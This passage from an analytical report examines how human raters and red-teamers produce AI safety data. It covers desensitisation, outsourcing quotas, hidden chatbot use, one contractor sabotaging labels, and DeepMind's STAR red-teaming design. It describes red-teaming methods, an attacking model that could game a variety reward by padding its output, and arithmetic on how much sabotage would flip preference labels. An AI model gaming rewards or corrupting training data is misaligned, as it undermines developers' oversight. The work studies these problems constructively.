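| Avoidance | 920 | 46% | 80 of the 200 worst answers have no label |

Numbing and avoidance reduce the share of "harmful" labels by almost the same amount. A developer who saw only that drop couldn't tell whether to correct the borderline labels or replace the missing ones.

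Numbing would probably do less damage to preference data, in which raters choose between two answers, than to the safe-or-unsafe labels used to train filters. If both answers seem 5 points milder, the worse one still seems worse. If exposure instead shrinks every reaction by a fifth, answers that once seemed to score 80 and 60 for severity now seem to score 64 and 48. The order is unchanged, but the gap has fallen from 20 points to 16, which makes a careless mistake more likely.

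This protection could fail if people become numb to some kinds of harm and not others. *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* (2020) reports a similar pattern among the staff it interviewed. They were distressed when they first saw such material, but their reactions faded with repetition and became strong again only when the content was new. One investigator said, "I would happily eat sandwiches while doing it." A rater who mostly sees hate speech might similarly become used to slurs but remain sensitive to an unfamiliar kind of threat, and so choose the wrong answer when comparing the two.

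Raters who become less sensitive to disturbing material do not necessarily label it less accurately, though. The Polish students said how offensive they found a statement, whereas a safety rater may have to decide whether an answer breaks a written rule. A person can recognise a threat without being shaken by it. Reduced sensitivity may even protect raters and help them keep doing the job, although it could also bias the data. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes emotional desensitisation as a natural adaptation among content moderators, who try to keep some distance at work without losing their emotional reactions in the rest of their lives.

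In the Korean study, some participants felt hurt by answers that used statistics to justify the stereotype, but made themselves label the answers safe because they thought a professional should ignore personal discomfort. Others briefly wondered whether the stereotype was true. Both reactions could lower harm ratings even as distress rose, so distressed raters are not necessarily stricter. Participants also used their discomfort to decide where to press the chatbot next, so a numbed red-teamer might miss promising lines of attack.

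*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) lists avoiding reminders of the content among the trauma symptoms that moderators have reported. Someone with this symptom might avoid items before seeing them, by skipping certain categories or leaving the job. Companies' efforts to protect workers can also reduce the amount of data on serious harms. DeepMind set strict limits on how many examples of each harm it collected, and raised them only if workers did not report problems. It collected 4,302 ratings for its rule against claiming to have feelings, but only 517 for threats and 284 for sexual aggression. The limits were only part of the reason, because DeepMind also began work on the rules covering more harmful content later.

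### The missing study of the same raters over time

Resignations can even lower average scores the way numbing would. If 20 of 100 raters give an insulting answer a score of 80 and the rest give it 50, the average is 56. If half of the more sensitive raters then quit, the average falls to about 53, although nobody's judgement has changed. Researchers would have to compare each rater's later labels with their earlier ones to tell resignations from numbing.

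A search found no study that tracked raters' harm labels against their cumulative exposure. The closest work covers only part of this relationship. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025) followed moderators for 18 months while they used a psychological support program, but it tracked their well-being rather than their labels. The experiments on desensitisation measured judgements, but only over minutes.

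Research on changes in accuracy has the same gap. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) built a system that decides whether to trust a model or a human expert whose reliability changes over time. For a test on ordinary pictures, they used records from real people, nine of whom lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session despite passing attention checks. For hate speech, they had to simulate the changes because their dataset didn't record raters' accuracy over time.

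Developers with long-serving raters could fill this gap by recording how much disturbing material each person has seen and occasionally repeating an item. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* repeated items in this way with harmless sentences. Developers would also need to record which items people skip and compare the early labels of raters who leave with those of raters who stay. If a second group labelled harmless text on the same schedule, developers could see how much of any change was due to ordinary fatigue.

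## What workers and practitioners report

Companies publish very little of the data they hold that could link a rater's workload, instructions and exposure to the labels that person gave. Most of what outsiders know about the daily work comes from workers and the documents they leak. These accounts can establish that a practice exists, especially when a document or the company's own reply confirms it. They can't show how common the practice is, because people with a complaint are more likely to speak up. Outsiders also can't tell from them how the practice affected a model, because they don't have the labels.

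### Sama's quota

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya. The passages described sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and OpenAI used the workers' labels to build a detector of toxic text for ChatGPT. For the TIME investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) interviewed four of the roughly three dozen workers and read hundreds of pages of internal documents.

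Three of the workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said it asked for 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, so the difference matters:

| Source of the figure | Passages per shift | Minutes per passage | Words a person could read in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, upper figure | 250 | 2.2 | 520 |
| Workers, lower figure | 150 | 3.6 | 860 |
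| Sama | 70 | 7.7 | 1,850 |

The last column assumes a reading speed of 240 words a minute, with no breaks and no time spent choosing labels. Most people could read nearly every passage in full at Sama's figure, but at the workers' upper figure they would have to skim unless most passages were short. TIME's report doesn't give the average length.

The contracts allow a rough check. OpenAI valued them at about $150,000 and paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which implies about 12,000 hours, or 1,333 nine-hour shifts. At Sama's figure of 70 passages per shift, the workers would have labelled about 93,000 passages, which fits "tens of thousands". At 150 per shift, they would have labelled about 200,000. This favours Sama's figure as an estimate of average output. But workers may have fallen short of their quotas, and the higher quota would also fit if two or three people labelled each passage.

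OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Either figure could still be correct, since a vendor can impose a quota that its client never requested. Sama confirmed in its reply that workers had an expected number of passages, so only the number is in dispute.

All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally and that counselling sessions were rare because of the pressure to be productive. Sama said that licensed therapists were accessible at any time. Both accounts could be true if therapists were available but workers felt too much pressure to stop labelling and see them.

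Workers who stopped handling the disturbing material would also have lost substantial pay. Junior labellers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content, almost 30% of the two combined. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could opt out without penalty. When Sama cancelled the project in early 2022, most of the workers moved to lower-paid tasks without the bonus, and others lost their jobs.

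### Questions that may have gone unanswered

One Sama worker had to label a story in which a rape victim later seemed to take part willingly. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment. If nobody replied, she had to decide for herself, and a colleague with a similar story might have decided differently. Labellers' commission depended partly on speed, which gave them a reason not to ask questions.

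A more serious misunderstanding ended the partnership. In February 2022, Sama began a pilot project to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI. Sama said that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" mentioning illegal categories only after the work had begun. OpenAI said it had never intended Sama to collect images of child sexual abuse and called the episode a miscommunication. The companies disagree about who was to blame, but both describe a failure in the instructions about clearly illegal material.

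### Raters who use AI in secret

OpenAI's contractors can now save time by letting a chatbot do the rating, an option Sama's workers lacked. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three contractors for the news site 404 Media and obtained internal documents about their work. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time", and that in a group of thousands there were "tons that have been caught".

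A contractor who admitted using AI said they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. The contractor shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

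The documents and Mercor's reply leave little doubt that some raters use AI. The number of dismissals would be a poor measure of how many do, because it excludes those who weren't caught.

No one outside the companies knows how raters' use of chatbots has affected the data. A chatbot may sometimes judge an answer better than a tired person would, but raters who consult the same chatbot share its mistakes. The developer may also be training a model on that model's own judgments while believing they came from people.

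On OpenAI's projects, a second group of contractors reviews the work of the first. According to one of the leaked documents, these reviewers must not use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, or use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They must judge whether a rater has used AI from "the overall pattern, not one clue". Typical clues include repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work. Reviewers must not tell raters why they suspect them, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

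The ban on detection software is sensible, but human reviewers can also be wrong. Suppose 500 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers correctly suspect 80% of them but also wrongly suspect 5% of the others. They would catch 400 people who used AI and accuse 475 who didn't. People who write formulaic English or work quickly would be especially at risk, and would have trouble contesting an accusation without knowing its basis. Mercor says it acts only on confirmed cases, but without a published error rate, outsiders can't judge how reliable the confirmation is.

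### A rater who picks the worst answer

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had trained models for various AI companies and wanted to sabotage them. This person either paid "zero attention to the results" and chose at random, or deliberately picked the worst answer. The contractor doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

Arithmetic mostly supports that doubt. Random choices weaken a majority preference but don't reverse it. Choosing the worse answer every time can reverse it, but only if saboteurs supply a large enough share of the labels:

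share needed = 1 − 0.5 / P

If 90% of other raters' labels favour the better answer, saboteurs would have to supply more than 44% of all labels to make the majority favour the worse one. If only 60% do, saboteurs would need about 17%. Five prolific crowdworkers could supply that many when the work is as concentrated as it was in Anthropic's early preference data.

Nobody has corroborated this contractor's account, and we can't estimate from one anonymous person how many others do the same. Still, it is a reason not to treat every odd label as a sincere minority view. Repeating items should expose workers who choose at random, because their answers will be inconsistent, but it would miss anyone who reliably picks the worst answer.

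### Time limits for Google's raters

Contractors for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI assistance, but some of the people who rate AI answers for Google say raters were told to use it. Andrew Lauzon works for the vendor GlobalLogic and belongs to the Alphabet Workers Union. In an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, he said that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Google's chatbot, Gemini, instead of doing their own research. He said this was to save time: "just ask Gemini, be done in five minutes and move on".

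Google doesn't publish the size of this workforce. In The Nation (2025), someone who works with GlobalLogic's raters estimates that there are up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. GlobalLogic declined to comment for that article. Complaints about speed go back at least to 2023, when Bloomberg interviewed workers at two other contractors, Appen and Accenture. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, some earned as little as $14 an hour reviewing answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, at "breakneck speeds".

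Accounts that AWU-CWA and TechEquity collected in 2025 describe pressure to work quickly. Each task has an average estimated time. One contractor on Google projects had five minutes per task and said managers monitored the time closely. Another recalled a meeting at which the man in charge of Google rating projects told them, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". He explained that the vendor had not yet won the project. A vendor competing for a contract therefore has its own reason to speed up raters, regardless of what the client wants.

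A worker for the vendor Telus said that workers who exceed the estimated time for a task aren't paid for the extra minutes. The worker gave the example of having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video, which might last three hours, breaks the rules. If a three-hour video contains a one-minute violation at a random point, someone who watches five minutes has roughly a 3% chance of seeing it. Skipping through the video would improve the odds, but a "safe" label would still be weak evidence that the video follows the rules.

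A fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions to the instructions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. When a rule changes, two identical answers can receive different labels, and the difference will look like disagreement or carelessness unless someone records which version of the instructions each rater used.

Google also changed its policy on expertise in late 2024, according to a TechCrunch report that AWU-CWA and TechEquity cite. Raters could previously skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge, which left gaps that an expert could fill. The new rules encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. Every item therefore gets a label, including some in which a fluent but dangerous error may fool every lay reader.

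### A survey of 160 data workers

AWU-CWA and TechEquity also surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Their employers included 28 vendors, among them Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Have to meet an average estimated time | 69% |
| Skip or escalate tasks at least occasionally because the time is too short | More than 60% |
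| Do so frequently, every week | 33% |
| Find the metrics for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear | 86% |
| Get tasks they aren't trained for at least several times a week | 46% |
| Have no mental health support from their employer | 62% |
| Have a time limit on work with sensitive content | 1% |

Among workers given an estimated time for a task, more than half said it was often too short to complete the task accurately. The figures on skipping suggest that time limits affect which items get labeled as well as how carefully people read them. The dataset may improve if raters pass long or confusing items to someone with more time, but it loses the hardest cases if raters skip them and nobody else labels them.

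These percentages describe the people who answered the survey, who may differ greatly from data workers in general. The organisers piloted the questionnaire with members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. If 30% of all data workers had too little time, and those workers were three times as likely as others to respond, they would make up 56% of respondents (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7)). A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias.

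The union wants to organise these workers, so it has an interest in the result, and the publication contains no replies from the vendors. Still, the survey is strong evidence that the practices exist, because workers with different employers independently described estimated times, unclear metrics and unpaid suspensions. The finding on mental health support is easier to verify than an opinion about time pressure, since a vendor could disprove it by showing what it offers.

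Unclear metrics may distort labels even when workers have plenty of time. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers, said the projects were subjective but managers liked to call them objective. The worker, a business expert, had seen a reviewer without that expertise mark down a response. Managers discouraged appeals and advised workers to raise their average by doing more tasks. These raters have good reason to predict what the reviewer wants instead of reporting what they think. If they did, agreement would rise, and the reviewer's errors would spread through the data.

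### Two hours to break a model, or no pay

Most of this testimony concerns rating, but the former Outlier worker also described adversarial testing. Each task had a two-hour limit, and the worker had to keep going "until we got the AI to break". If that didn't happen within two hours, the worker was paid nothing.

Paying testers only for successful attempts is harsher than the base pay plus bounties in *IH-Challenge*. A tester who succeeds in half of the tasks earns half the advertised rate, however good the failed attempts were. It is therefore safest for testers to reuse a trick that has worked before and avoid topics that the developer has guarded well. As the deadline approaches, they also have a strong incentive to present a doubtful answer as a success.

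The rule could also distort the attack success rate. Suppose testers start 100 tasks and break the model in 50. If the other 50 expire and leave no record, the developer receives 50 successes and no failures, and can't tell whether the model broke half the time or every time. This is only a possibility, because it is unclear from the account which records Outlier kept or which company's model it was testing.

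### Opting out of disturbing material

In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 70% of workers said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. Others faced indirect pressure. A Telus worker who had seen videos of people dying said opting out might leave them with no tasks. A contractor on Google projects had to ask a team leader for permission to leave a distressing task.

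Some people choose this work, including one contractor who always signed up for sensitive tasks because of their experience as a victims' advocate. Such volunteers may judge abuse better than the average rater. But if most people who can avoid the material do so, the labels on the worst content come from a mixture of confident specialists and people who couldn't afford to refuse. Developers who recruit a varied pool overall could still end up with a narrow group rating the most serious harms.

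Testimony also describes the numbing that psychologists have measured over minutes, here after months of exposure. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who had spent eight hours a day in Kenya annotating pornography frame by frame for an AI data company, and then worked a second job exchanging sexual messages with strangers. After months of this, he had insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. He said of seeing someone naked, "I don't even feel it." He now helps lead the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care.

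His account is evidence of serious harm to one person, and he reports that other labellers had similar symptoms. It doesn't show that his labels became less accurate, and the two jobs make it impossible to attribute the harm to annotation alone.

### Copilot's raters and the question nobody asked them

Workers sometimes encounter disturbing material in jobs unrelated to safety. Contractors who rate image edits by Microsoft's chatbot Copilot see a user's request, the uploaded picture and two edited versions, and choose the better edit. Cox (2026), in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts*, reports from leaked documents and an interview with one worker that many requests are sexual, including requests to alter photographs of real women, and that others promote anorexia. One contractor wrote "I recoiled" on an internal message board.

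The instructions tell contractors to trust their intuition and, when in doubt, "go with your first impression". This may be reasonable for spotting a badly drawn hand, but it would be poor advice for judging harm, because a first impression can miss context or reflect the rater's prejudices. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026) lists the criteria: whether the edit follows the request, whether it preserves the rest of the picture, whether it has visible defects, and its overall quality. The criteria don't include whether Copilot should have made the edit.

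If Microsoft trained a model on these choices without any other safeguard, the model would learn to carry out harmful requests more skilfully, even if the labels were accurate. Microsoft may filter out such items before training or teach refusal with separate data, but the leaked documents that Cox describes don't show whether it does. The company told 404 Media that it uses customer data as its terms of use describe, including to improve products and enforce its code of conduct. That reply addresses users' privacy but not the contractors' complaints.

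### How researchers choose their raters

The people who design red-teaming datasets have more control over these conditions than the people who label the data. Of the eight researchers in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study who used human evaluation, one recruited raters on Mechanical Turk, and others relied on students or colleagues. Most had no particular criterion for choosing raters. One described his raters as well educated, with graduate degrees and a good understanding of English, which is evidence of their competence but doesn't show whose idea of harm they applied.

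Only the interviewee who had used Mechanical Turk saw significant drawbacks in his choice of raters. He worried that anonymous workers might rush carelessly to earn money. Students and colleagues may be more careful, but they are likely to share the researcher's training and assumptions. None of the other interviewees raised this problem. All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science. None had worked with an expert from outside the field on red-teaming, although one said that judging instructions for making poison gas requires a professional.

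Practitioners also reused definitions of harm from earlier projects with little scrutiny. One interviewee measured offensiveness with a classifier based on Facebook's Bot Adversarial Dialogue, whose crowdworkers all lived in the United States, and acknowledged that he had "inherited" its definition of toxicity. Another considered his dataset representative because it covered every category in a published taxonomy, but the dataset would share any gaps in that taxonomy. A third built a dataset about stigmas and kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

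Researchers often have practical reasons to reuse a definition, since a new method is easier to compare with earlier ones on the same data. But when several projects rely on the same source, their matching results don't independently confirm that its definition is sound.

The interviewees also had doubts about automated judges. One warned that researchers adopt AI judges without testing whether they suit the task. Another found that a popular judge could give different scores to the same prompt. He combined it with other evaluators, one of which only searched for harmful words. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees had studied single exchanges, so their datasets would miss harms that emerge over a longer conversation, whether people or AI did the rating.

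Alvarado Garcia and colleagues ranked potential interviewees by measures such as downloads and citations and approached the most prominent first, so these habits may affect many later projects. The interviews are less informative about companies. Fifteen participants were PhD students, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part (19%), compared with 19 of the 60 other invitees (32%). Outsiders can check the datasets that academics publish for redundant prompts and questionable labels, but when a company's rater reports a five-minute limit for a three-hour video, only the company can check the label.

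## What good practice looks like and how well it has been tested

The organisers of a red-teaming program can change many of the conditions that workers complain about. Google DeepMind changed several at once in a program it ran in January 2024, which Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) describe in *STAR* ("SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming"). The program is the fullest published test of a design for human red-teaming. The design covers what people attack, who judges the results and what happens when raters disagree.

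### How STAR works

In the program, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, averaging about 16 turns each. Before each conversation, software randomly filled in a template. The red-teamer might have to break a rule against stereotypes, use a moderately adversarial approach, pretend to want entertainment, and target Asian women. Red-teamers chose only the topic. Everyone earned at least a local living wage for their time, so nobody gained by rushing.

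Random combinations spread the attacks over the whole list of harms. They also let the organisers separate the effects of different parameters, because each value appears alongside a balanced mix of the others. The chatbot was no more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped answers about one race or one gender than another, but it stereotyped women of colour more often than white men. Varying only race or only gender would not have revealed this.

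Two raters then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not", and explained their reasoning. If their ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations and gave a third rating. Attacks on a demographic group normally went to raters from that group. Medical professionals judged medical answers, and fact-checkers judged answers about public affairs.

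### STAR steered red-teamers but did not widen their range

Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR with Anthropic's 2022 program, the 2023 DEF CON event, and real conversations that users had flagged as undesirable. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and sorted them by meaning into 20 clusters. The formula for the effective number of contributors also works for themes, if each p is a cluster's share of the conversations:

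| Source | Most common themes | Share in the three largest clusters | Effective number of themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender stereotypes, racism, medicine | 56% | 7.4 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Malicious requests, sexual or other creative writing, crime | 52% | 8.3 |
| DEF CON, 2023 | AI training and refusals, personal data, passwords | 43% | 10.3 |
| Flagged by users | Advice, software, refusals | 55% | 7.3 |

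By this measure, the two open-ended programs had somewhat broader coverage than STAR, although Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions do not give broader coverage than structured ones. DeepMind had deliberately concentrated STAR on hate speech and stereotypes, and its red-teamers focused on those subjects as instructed. In the other two programs, people clustered around subjects that the organisers had not singled out. STAR therefore shows that organisers can control what red-teamers target, so coverage depends on which subjects the organisers list.

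The spread across races and genders in that list was fairly even, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. DeepMind could not recruit enough people from those three groups to judge the attacks.

None of the three programs looked much like ordinary use. Three clusters held 55% of the conversations that users flagged, but only 2% of STAR's, 4% of Anthropic's and 18% of DEF CON's. Some users may have flagged answers for being unhelpful, so the gap doesn't directly measure missed harms. It still suggests that a list of harms should draw on real complaints as well as a company's policy.

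The comparison is observational, and the programs used different chatbots, people and dates, any of which could have affected the topics. A fair test would give similar people the same chatbot and randomly assign half of them to receive STAR's instructions and the rest to receive a single open-ended sentence.

### What matching changed

The evidence for matching raters to the group under attack is better, because DeepMind deliberately sent some conversations to raters from outside the group:

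| Rule | Matched raters who said the chatbot broke it | Unmatched raters who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 40–41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. The paper's text gives a wider overall gap (45% against 30%), but its tables list the second figure as 38% or 39%.

Matched raters more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Unmatched raters were more likely to accept a disclaimer, but also more likely to blame the chatbot for failing to challenge a user's prejudice. Matching therefore changes which answers raters consider harmful as well as how many. Part of the gap could instead arise because matched and unmatched raters mostly judged different conversations, or because the instructions told matched raters that members of a group are best placed to recognise harm to it, which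 may have made them more inclined to find it.

DeepMind also had members of the targeted group carry out about half of the attacks on that group. They broke the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for outsiders, and broke any rule in 41%, compared with 35%. Neither difference was significant. Because the instructions supplied the target, the comparison tests skill and gives little evidence on whether people from different backgrounds would think of different harms. But the Korean students who provoked insults about their own universities became markedly more distressed. Without evidence that people are better at attacking their own group, developers have little reason to assign them that task.

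### What arbitration adds

STAR's raters still disagreed often. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Anthropic's reviewers had agreed about as much without a definition of harm.

In their written explanations, raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing a stereotype "promotes" it, and about whether the chatbot is at fault when a user has tricked it. Organisers can settle such questions in the next version of the instructions, which is probably the main benefit of arbitration. Most arbitrators weighed both arguments instead of simply siding with one rater. But Weidinger and colleagues did not compare the arbitrators' verdicts with those of a third rater who had not read the explanations, so it is unclear whether arbitration makes labels more accurate. Arbitrators could also favour whichever rater writes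 better.

### Detailed rules and creative attacks

One objection to STAR is that requiring people to follow five parameters leaves them less room to try something unexpected. Weidinger and colleagues accept that the parameters may make it harder for experts to use their knowledge, and suggest offering them as starting points. They also think five is about as many parameters as people can keep in mind.

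OpenAI deals with the conflict by running both open-ended and structured campaigns. Ahmad and colleagues report that open-ended testing of the image generator DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in its protections against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write more prompts like some of the red-teamers' and turned the results into repeatable tests. Red-teamers also discovered that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, a fault that a list based on earlier chatbots would probably have left out.

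According to Ahmad and colleagues, an ordinary chat window encourages exploration, while labelling software directs people to specific tasks and produces tidier data. They also recommend letting outside experts revise the company's list of areas to test.

Open-ended instructions are unlikely to produce exploration if people have no time for it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises and found that crowds with limited time concentrated on harms that were easy to produce. Experts usually had fewer limits and investigated their subjects in more detail. Combining open and structured work therefore seems sensible, but nobody appears to have tested how much of each a program needs.

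### How much support each practice has

| Practice | Support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly assembled instructions | Tested on red-teaming | Whether they beat open-ended ones in an experiment |
| Raters from the group under attack | Tested on red-teaming | Whether their labels are more accurate |
| Piloting two versions of the instructions | Tested on related work | How much human red-teamers' attacks would differ |
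| Keeping individual labels | Tested on related work | How much of the benefit comes from having more data |
| Random order and repeated items | Tested on related work | How fast harm labels drift |
| Paying for time or variety | Only recommended for people; variety rewards tested on AI red-teamers | Whether either improves people's attacks |
| Capping each person's share | Only recommended | Whether the gain in variety outweighs the loss of skilled work |
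| Opt-outs, previews, rotation and counselling | Only recommended, though developers use several | How they affect the data |
| Publishing the instructions | Only recommended | Whether it leads to better programs |

### A pilot of two sets of instructions

Experiments on hate speech labels and photographs of buildings show that changing a task's layout or rules can alter people's answers. The only comparison of red-teaming instructions used AI attackers. It is hard to predict which way a change will shift the answers, so a developer has good reason to try a new version of a task before using it on a whole dataset.

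Suppose a developer's current instructions define discrimination in one sentence, and a new draft adds examples. The developer randomly assigns each rater to one version, and both groups rate the same answers, in random order, for the same pay. Raters using the current version label about 30% of answers harmful. The developer wants the test to detect a rise to 35%, since training could amplify a shift of that size.

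With the usual conventions (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of independent labels is:

labels per version = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here that is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,370. But labels from one person are not independent, because some raters are stricter than others. If each rater supplies m labels, and r is the correlation between labels from the same rater, the developer has to multiply the total by:

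1 + (m − 1) × r

With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45 and the total rises to about 4,700. A pilot that ignored the correlation would be less than a third of the size it needs to be.

| Labels per rater | Labels needed per version | Raters needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,370 | 1,370 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 50 | 4,700 | 95 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 75 |

At this correlation, extra labels from the same people soon stop helping, and the developer needs about 69 raters per version however many labels each one provides. With 25 raters, the developer could instead start them all on the current version, then switch a random half to the new one a week before the rest. Comparing each rater's labels with their own earlier ones removes most of the effect of some raters being stricter than others, and the raters who have not yet switched show how much labeling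 would have changed without the new version.

A rise to 35% would not show which version is better. The developer still has to look at the answers where the two groups differ most and ask the people who wrote the policy what they meant.

The cost of a pilot is a reasonable objection. In STAR, collecting at least two ratings for each of 8,360 conversations took 1,622 hours, or just under six minutes per rating. At that speed and $20 an hour, the pilot's 9,400 ratings would cost about $18,000. Relabelling 100,000 conversations because of a mistake in the instructions would cost more than ten times as much. A small organisation could run a smaller pilot that detects only larger differences, such as a rise from 30% to 45%, which takes about 550 labels per version, from 11 raters.

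Piloting instructions for red-teamers is harder, because one person's attacks probably resemble each other more than one person's labels do. If the correlation between one person's attacks were 0.2 and each person made 50 attacks, detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 35% would take about 300 red-teamers per version. Anthropic's whole 2022 program had 324. The need for so many people may be one reason researchers have used simulations. Feffer and colleagues point out that rewriting instructions costs almost nothing compared with building a stronger attacker, but testing the new instructions on people can be expensive.

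### Keeping every rater's label

Individual labels allow comparisons between groups of raters that a majority label makes impossible. For each AI-generated picture and its prompt, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) repeatedly drew five ratings from one demographic group and five from everyone else. In the bias category, South Asian, Latino and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 prompt-picture pairs that the other raters would have passed.

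Keeping each rater's label may also produce better models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 answers to gender-related prompts, some of them from red-teaming data. About three people rated each answer. They then trained seven small and medium-sized models on the toxicity ratings. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes, and using a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than using a yes-or-no label.

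The full set contained about three ratings for every majority vote, so the models trained on it may have benefited partly from having more data. A chatbot could also become less toxic by refusing more often, without any improvement in judgement. A fairer comparison would use equal amounts of data and also measure needless refusals.

Another approach keeps raters' demographic groups but not their individual identities. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) describes a model that uses both the rater's group and the group a comment targets. It predicted toxicity better on two datasets. This is useful where judgements depend on which group is targeted, as they did for hate speech in STAR.

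### Repeated items and daily audits

Random order and hidden repeats can show that a rater's standard has changed, as in the study of annoying sentences in research papers, but not whether the new standard is worse. When raters in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* returned to their first texts, the psychologists and communication experts listed 43% more possible consequences of the social influence they had read about, while teachers, parents and adolescents listed barely more than before. The researchers interpret the change as growing competence, though a question-and-answer session after the first round may have contributed.

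Developers therefore also need items whose correct labels the policy writers have already decided. If a rater's answers to repeated items move closer to those labels, the rater is learning.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety dataset built with this sort of supervision. A data company supplied a stable core of 20 to 30 long-term raters from different regions, who received training, completed a trial run and had to pass an exam. The researchers reviewed a pilot batch of 200 conversations themselves and sent poor work back for correction. They then inspected a random sample of new labels every day to prevent drift.

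This is close to what the evidence supports, and the opposite of anonymous piecework. But the account of the audits gives no error rates, so we can't tell how much they helped. Small samples are also better for finding mistakes than for measuring change. An auditor who checks 20 labels from someone with a 10% error rate has an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% would take about 430 audited labels from each period, by the same formula as in the pilot. And because audits compare raters with the auditor, they will miss any mistake that both would make.

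### Whether AI judges remove the problem

In that project, three AI models from different companies first labelled all 32,460 conversations. Mo and colleagues accepted a label if all three models agreed on both the verdict and the categories of harm, as they did for 20,133 conversations. Human raters judged the other 12,327, or 38%.

Dividing the work this way saves time but leaves people with only the hardest cases. It is weakest on the 62% of cases where the models agreed, because nobody reviews a mistake that all three share. A developer can check for such mistakes with little work. If people review 300 randomly chosen unanimous labels and find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unanimous labels are wrong, or about 200 here. Even a few errors of the same kind would be a reason to send that whole category to people.

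### Paying for time or variety

James recommends hourly rates based on how long the work actually takes, extra pay for complex items, and no tight time limits. The advice is well founded, but nobody has tested it by randomly assigning red-teamers to hourly pay or piecework. STAR paid for time but also changed almost everything else, so its results can't isolate the effect of paying for time.

Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush but doesn't reward exploration. A bonus for attacks that differ from earlier ones might, but the only direct evidence comes from AI red-teamers. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an OpenAI method that rewards an attacking model for variety. The model could raise its variety score by adding arbitrary text, so the researchers penalized length. They also multiplied the separate rewards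 instead of adding them. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for variety has the same sum as one that scores 0.5 for each, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25. A high score on one measure therefore can't make up for a very low score on the other.

People paid according to a similarity score would probably discover the same trick. A human judge of novelty would be safer but slower, and red-teamers might start trying to guess what that person likes. Assigning targets at random, as STAR does, produces variety without a bonus.

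Developers could learn more by studying the effects of changes they make anyway. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) uses Google's decision to triple its rewards for software flaws as a natural experiment on how higher pay affects what people find. An AI developer that changes its bounties could publish the same kind of comparison.

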